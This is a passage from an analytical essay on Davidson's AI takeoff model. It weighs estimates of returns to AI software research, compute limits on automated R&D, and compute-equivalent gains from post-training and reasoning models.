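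All the values in the table would be lower if research input grew faster than 36% a year, as it probably has recently. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) cites two- to threefold annual growth in the total staff of leading labs between 2023 and 2025, though not all of these people are researchers. The data explanation also implies faster growth in input. Millidge estimated that two companies supplying training data to AI labs each had revenue of around $1 billion, and a count of research authors doesn't include their work.

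*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) also points out that existing estimates of r use the cost of training models, whereas the number of AI researchers depends on the cost of running them. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) relies mainly on running costs and estimates that efficiency improves by a factor of about 2.5 a year, while OpenAI's staff grew by a factor of about 2.3 a year. These correspond to continuous growth rates of 0.92 and 0.85, and dividing the first by the second gives an r of about 1.1, barely above the threshold.

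### Davidson's later estimates

Davidson has revised his own figure twice. In *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (March 2025), Eth and Davidson started from Epoch AI's estimate for image recognition, r = 1.4 (range 0.8 to 2.4). They regarded the measured rate for language models, about 3 times a year, as conservative because it leaves out everything developers do after pre-training, where a single innovation often improves efficiency by more than a factor of five. Allowing for this and for new capabilities, they raised the range for r to 1 to 4, then cut it to 0.5 to 2 because past researchers had growing computing power and AI researchers on fixed hardware would not.

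In August, Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, set out the adjustments one by one:

| Adjustment | r afterwards |
|---|---|
| Epoch AI's estimate for image recognition | 1.4 |
| More efficient training also produces more capable AI | 2.8 |
| Gains after pre-training | 4 |
| No growth in compute for experiments | 3 |
| No growth in the scale of hardware | 1.7 |
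| Discoveries become harder as software nears its limits | 1.2 |

Their final estimate of r is almost the same as the value Davidson started with in 2023, although most of the steps behind it are judgment calls and their range is 0.4 to 3.6. The new r also counts gains in capability, so the two values don't measure quite the same thing.

Ho replied in the Epoch AI review that such estimates still credit researchers with gains that came from larger training runs. His best guess of tenfold progress a year would raise r several-fold, but if much of that progress came from scaling, the relevant figure, for fixed hardware, is far lower. On balance, he thought a software-driven explosion was possible but less likely than he had believed before studying the evidence.

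The criticism is strongest against an r calculated directly from a measured rate, such as 2.75. It is weaker against 1.2, because Davidson and Houlden already made a similar correction in their fifth step. They reasoned that each new scale of hardware had given researchers a fresh set of easy discoveries, so they multiplied r by 9/16, the ratio of the two doubling times measured for image recognition. Forethought's comparison for language models, 7 months against 13, implies a cut of about the same size. But both ratios are rough, and a somewhat larger cut would take r below 1.

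### Research on a fixed stock of chips

Even a high r might not help if AI researchers ran out of computing power for experiments. Eth and Davidson answered that better software reduces the compute each experiment needs, so the same chips can run more of them. Researchers can also learn from small runs, as OpenAI did when it predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of its compute. And some improvements, such as better prompts, need few large experiments.

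Scale-dependent inventions weaken the second of these answers. A method whose advantage appears only in large runs may look useless in small ones, and most of the gains that Gundlach and colleagues found came from such methods. Davidson has replied that progress didn't slow when experiments at the largest scale became rarer. Josephson thought this overlooked the size of "small" experiments at leading labs, which may now use hundreds of advanced chips. Forethought adds, in Davidson's favor, that if each scale of compute makes new methods available, AI researchers working with far larger computers than today's might find many that nobody has been able to test.

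Dividing research among many workers causes losses too. In Davidson and Houlden's simple model, replacing each human researcher with 30 equally able AIs makes software progress only 2.8 times as fast, because the AIs duplicate work and share the same chips. Having each AI also think 30 times as fast multiplies the speed by a further 5.5, since faster thinking avoids the duplication. Together, these changes increase mental work 900-fold and speed up progress about 15-fold. Davidson and Houlden used a median speed-up of 8-fold in their forecast, partly because weaker AI systems would already have made the easiest discoveries.

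## Post-training and reasoning models: what the report included and what it left out

The 2024 estimate of 2.7 times a year covers pre-training. Since late 2024, much of the improvement in AI has come from post-training, which trains a model further once it can predict text, and from letting models think for longer before they answer. Davidson's 2023 report was built around training compute, but it also discussed longer thinking in detail. The larger gaps in his framework are post-training and the data and practice tasks it requires.

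### Trading training compute for thinking time

In the summary published by Open Philanthropy, Davidson wrote that a model often performs better if it can write many answers and submit the best. He cited OpenAI researchers, who found that having a model generate 100 solutions to each maths problem and then evaluating which was best helped as much as making the model 30 times larger.

Generating the 100 solutions takes about three times as much compute as generating one answer with the larger model, not counting the evaluation. But training the larger model takes at least 30 times as much compute as training the small one, and about 900 times as much if training data grow in proportion to model size. A developer who needs relatively few answers therefore saves a lot of compute by choosing the small model.

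Davidson expected AGI developers to have plenty of compute for letting their systems think longer. His best guess was that AGI would take 10^36 FLOP to train with 2020 algorithms and 10^16 FLOP per second to run. Chips that could finish the training run in about four months would perform 10^29 FLOP per second, enough to run ten trillion AGIs. Far fewer would be useful, so developers could stop training earlier and use the surplus for thinking. In one of his examples, they train a system with 10^34 FLOP, a hundredth of the requirement, and run it on enough compute for 100 billion full AGIs, which might give them the output of one billion.

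He guessed that this could shrink the training run needed for full automation by one to three orders of magnitude, possibly more. Including it in the Full Takeoff Model made his best-guess date for AGI about five years earlier. An earlier version of the model had the trade-off switched off. In *Takeoff speed report, reviewer questions*, a reviewer objected that it should not be left out, because the results were so sensitive to it and the case for it was so strong. The limit on this trade-off ranked seventh in the published list of inputs by their effect on takeoff speed.

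The trade-off between training compute and the compute a model uses to answer varies. The *Takeoff speeds report* cites a 2021 study by Andy Jones of the board game Hex, in which ten times more training compute cut the compute needed during play for a given result by a factor of 15. The rate is similar for language models in MIRI's *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*. To reach 70% on GPQA Diamond, a test of PhD-level science questions, one model needed 111,300 tokens (short pieces of text), while a model trained with a tenth of the compute needed 1.6 million, about 14 times as many.

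The trade is also useful only over a limited range. Epoch AI's *Train Once, Deploy Many* says this range is often a few orders of magnitude, and the reviewer calculated about three at most. Davidson's guess of one to three is consistent with both.

### One software number for two costs

*Description of the Full Takeoff Model*, a mathematical guide to the simulation, uses a single quantity for software efficiency. Doubling it halves the physical compute needed to train a given AI system and to run it, because software efficiency raises the effective compute available for both. The two uses drive separate feedback loops. Larger effective training runs let AI automate more tasks, and more effective compute for running AI lets more copies work on each automated task.

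Davidson did separate training from running in an appendix to the *Takeoff speeds report*, where he gave each its own returns to research. He imagined AGIs with a fixed compute budget, half for training their successors and half for running them. If a round of research halves only the compute needed to run an AGI, the same budget runs twice as many in the next round. If it also halves the compute needed for training, the AGIs can train more capable successors with the same budget. He assumed that doubling training compute halves the thinking needed for a given result, so in this second case total output quadruples instead of doubling.

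The simulation uses a single number for software progress, which works well enough for an invention that reduces the compute needed both to train and to run a model. Reasoning models, which write out long chains of thought before answering, need less training compute to reach a given score but use more compute per answer.

The model also has no separate post-training stage with its own compute budget and rate of improvement. Any gain from post-training has to be included in the general software term, but Davidson based that term's rate on image classifiers that had no comparable stage.

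### What post-training is worth in compute

Six months after the report, Davidson and three co-authors tried to quantify such gains in *AI Capabilities Can Be Significantly Improved Without Expensive Retraining* (2023). They reviewed techniques that developers apply to a finished model, such as teaching it to use tools, prompting it better, or choosing among several answers. For each technique they estimated the compute-equivalent gain, which is the factor by which training compute would have to increase to produce the same improvement. They did this by comparing the improved model's score with the scores of unimproved models of various sizes.

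The gains were usually between 5 and 30 times, while fine-tuning typically took less than 1% of the compute used in the original training. Multiplying the gains together would greatly exaggerate the total, because the techniques helped with different tasks and several overlap. Some techniques, such as choosing among several answers, also need more compute each time the model is used.

In August 2025, Anson Ho and Arden Berg of Epoch AI applied the same idea to reasoning models. OpenAI had made o1, the first of these, by training a model on examples of reasoning and then using reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts problems and training strengthens whatever earns a good score. Ho and Berg assumed that o1 started from GPT-4o. They fitted an S-shaped curve to the benchmark scores and pre-training compute of OpenAI's GPT models, and found the point at which the curve reached o1's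 score:

compute-equivalent gain = compute at that point ÷ compute used to train GPT-4o

The calculation gave about 9 on GPQA Diamond. It was repeated with two mathematics tests and other OpenAI models, then with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and its successor, Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The results ranged from 1 to 100, with a central estimate of about 10. The reasoning models probably used less than 20% more training compute than the models they started from.

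Claude 3.7 Sonnet can answer with or without "extended thinking", so Ho and Berg could estimate how much of the gain came from reasoning training and how much from extended thinking. They attributed the improvement from 3.5 to 3.7 without extended thinking to reasoning training, and the further improvement with it switched on to extended thinking. The two contributed about equally. Because the gains multiply, splitting a tenfold gain equally means a factor of about 3.2 from each.

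The table shows how long ordinary software progress would take to deliver gains of these sizes.

| Compute-equivalent gain | Years at Davidson's 31% | Years at an 8.4-month doubling |
|---|---|---|
| 3.2× (reasoning training only) | 3.7 | 1.2 |
| 5× (low end for earlier techniques) | 5.2 | 1.6 |
| 10× (reasoning training and longer thinking) | 7.4 | 2.3 |
| 30× (high end for earlier techniques) | 11.0 | 3.4 |

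A single invention worth more than seven years of progress is weaker evidence against Davidson's rate than it looks, because it happened once and a yearly rate has to average it over a longer period. Spread over the five years from 2020 to 2025, a factor of 3.2 is equivalent to 1.26 times a year. Including it would raise Davidson's rate from 1.36 to 1.71 times a year, still well below the 2.7 that Ho and colleagues had estimated for pre-training alone. Reasoning models therefore widen a gap that already existed between his assumption and the evidence.

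### Paying once or paying every time

Only the gains from reasoning training fit Davidson's definition of software efficiency, because developers train the model once and it then does better on every later question. Longer thinking uses extra compute for each answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet writes 10 to 20 times as many tokens with extended thinking as without it.

Reasoning takes more compute per answer than even the larger model it replaces. Under the scaling rule that Davidson used, a training run 100 times larger produces a model that needs 10 times as much compute to run, so a run 10 times larger makes each answer take about 3 times as much. Reasoning avoids the larger run but makes each answer take 10 to 20 times as much. If the Full Takeoff Model counted the whole tenfold gain from reasoning as software, it would also let the same chips run ten times as many AIs, when in practice they could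 run fewer.

The effects of training and longer thinking can't be fully separated, because reasoning training also teaches a model to use a long chain of thought well. But the even split probably attributes too much to training. Even without extended thinking, 3.7 Sonnet writes two to three times as many tokens as 3.5 Sonnet, so some of the half attributed to training comes from longer thinking. When the two models are compared at the same answer length, longer thinking accounts for about 63% of the improvement in score on GPQA Diamond and over 80% on both mathematics tests. These are shares of percentage points, not of compute, so they don't translate directly into a new split, but they suggest that training contributes less than a factor of 3.2.

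Developers can also shift compute between running models and training them. *Inference Scaling and AI Governance*, from the AI policy research organisation GovAI, distinguishes thinking during deployment from thinking during training, in which a developer lets a model work on problems at great length and then trains a model on the results. If the new model can then give equally good answers with less thinking, part of the compute for those answers has moved from running to training, and belongs in Davidson's software term after all.

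### How far the tenfold estimate can be trusted

The model pairs are partly guesswork. Ho and Berg thought OpenAI might have built o3, another reasoning model in their comparison, from GPT-4.1 instead of GPT-4o. They inferred the Claude pair from Anthropic's description of 3.7 Sonnet as an upgraded 3.5 Sonnet. If Anthropic made other improvements between the two, the estimate includes their effect in the gain from reasoning.

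Another weakness probably pulls the estimate down. The fitted curve attributes all the progress of later GPT models to compute, although they also had better algorithms. It therefore overstates how much compute improves performance, and underestimates how much more compute GPT-4o would have needed to match o1.

The choice of tasks matters most for Davidson's purposes. Mathematics problems have answers that a computer can check, which gives reinforcement learning a clear signal. OpenAI found that o1-preview, an early version of o1, was hardly better than GPT-4o at personal writing and editing. Ho and Berg found little benefit from reasoning on benchmarks for creative writing and for guessing where a photograph was taken.

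The benefit extended beyond mathematics, though. Only about 10% of the benchmarks they examined showed essentially no improvement, and scores on most of the others rose by more than five percentage points. On AidanBench, which tests open-ended and creative answers, several reasoning models beat GPT-4.5, which had probably used more training compute. But benchmarks tend to use questions with definite answers, so a sample of them is likely to overstate the benefit of reasoning models.

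Davidson's effective FLOP gap ends when AI can do all cognitive tasks, including those that are hard to check. A tenfold gain in mathematics brings that point closer only if the hardest tasks benefit too. Cotra made much the same argument for discounting progress on ImageNet, and it seems stronger here because reasoning training depends directly on being able to score answers. Ho and Berg expected the benefits to spread but to remain larger for tasks that are easy to check.

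### Data and training environments

Davidson listed data and environments among the things his framework doesn't model. Better data counts as software progress, but the simulation includes neither spending on data nor a limit on its supply. He suggested that a fuller framework might include a "FLOP-data gap", which developers could cross with more compute or with better data and environments. He expected some of the forces that apply to compute, such as rising investment and automation by AI, to apply to data too. But he noted that the supply of high-quality data wasn't already doubling every one to three years.

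Davidson thought the omission could make his forecast wrong in either direction, depending on how quickly developers could increase the supply. He judged that takeoff would take about 30% longer than in the simulations, partly because they left out work such as gathering data.

Reinforcement learning has made this omission more important. A model learning to do office work or write software needs an environment to practise in, such as a copy of a website or a code repository, along with tasks and a way to score its attempts. In September 2025 *The Information* reported that Anthropic's leaders had discussed spending more than $1 billion on such environments over the following year. The supply could grow very quickly if AI systems can build and check environments themselves, but if experts have to write and grade the tasks by hand, a shortage of environments could hold back progress even when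 algorithms and chips are improving fast.

If reinforcement learning starts at 1% of a training run's compute, a developer can increase it tenfold while raising the total by only 9%, and a hundredfold while roughly doubling the total. During this period, capability can rise quickly with little change in training compute, which would appear as rapid software progress in efficiency measurements. Once reinforcement learning makes up half of the run, scaling it further takes about as much additional compute as scaling up pre-training. xAI said in July 2025 that it had trained Grok 4 with reinforcement learning at the scale of pre-training, so the early period was short for at least one developer.

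This makes it hard to estimate a separate yearly rate for post-training. The tenfold-a-year guess in Anson Ho's 2026 review covers pre-training and post-training together. The gains from 2024 and 2025 are a poor basis for extrapolation because they combine new methods with a rapid increase in compute from almost nothing.

### Whether one number still measures capability

Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that GPT-5 had used less training compute than GPT-4.5, which OpenAI had released six months earlier, because OpenAI had concentrated on post-training instead of a larger pre-training run. Epoch AI expected the decline to be temporary. Davidson defines software progress broadly, so this is an ordinary case of it in his framework. A better model from a smaller run means that software improved by more than physical compute fell.

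The reviewer of Davidson's draft doubted that the software term could cover advances like chain-of-thought prompting, in which a model writes out its steps. The reviewer thought this was a qualitative advance that efficiency measures like Hernandez and Brown's couldn't capture, and that a few more such tricks might produce AGI within years, much sooner than the simulation predicted.

Ho and Berg generally found a larger compute-equivalent gain for Claude 3.7 Sonnet when they gave it a larger thinking budget, even though the model and its training run were the same. No single figure for effective training compute can describe the model's ability, because that also depends on how much compute it uses for each answer. Davidson's trade-off between training and thinking accounts for this better than his software term does. The broad definition works for improvements that developers make once,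 but longer thinking needs a second number for the compute used per answer.

That second number matters more if AGI takes less compute to train. If training takes 10^36 FLOP and developers have enough compute to run ten trillion AGIs, they could still run 500 billion if each one needed 20 times as much compute. But Davidson warned that if AGI takes less than 10^28 FLOP to train, developers might not be able to run enough copies to speed up research much. In that case, a 20-fold increase in the compute needed to run each copy could delay the acceleration his model predicts.
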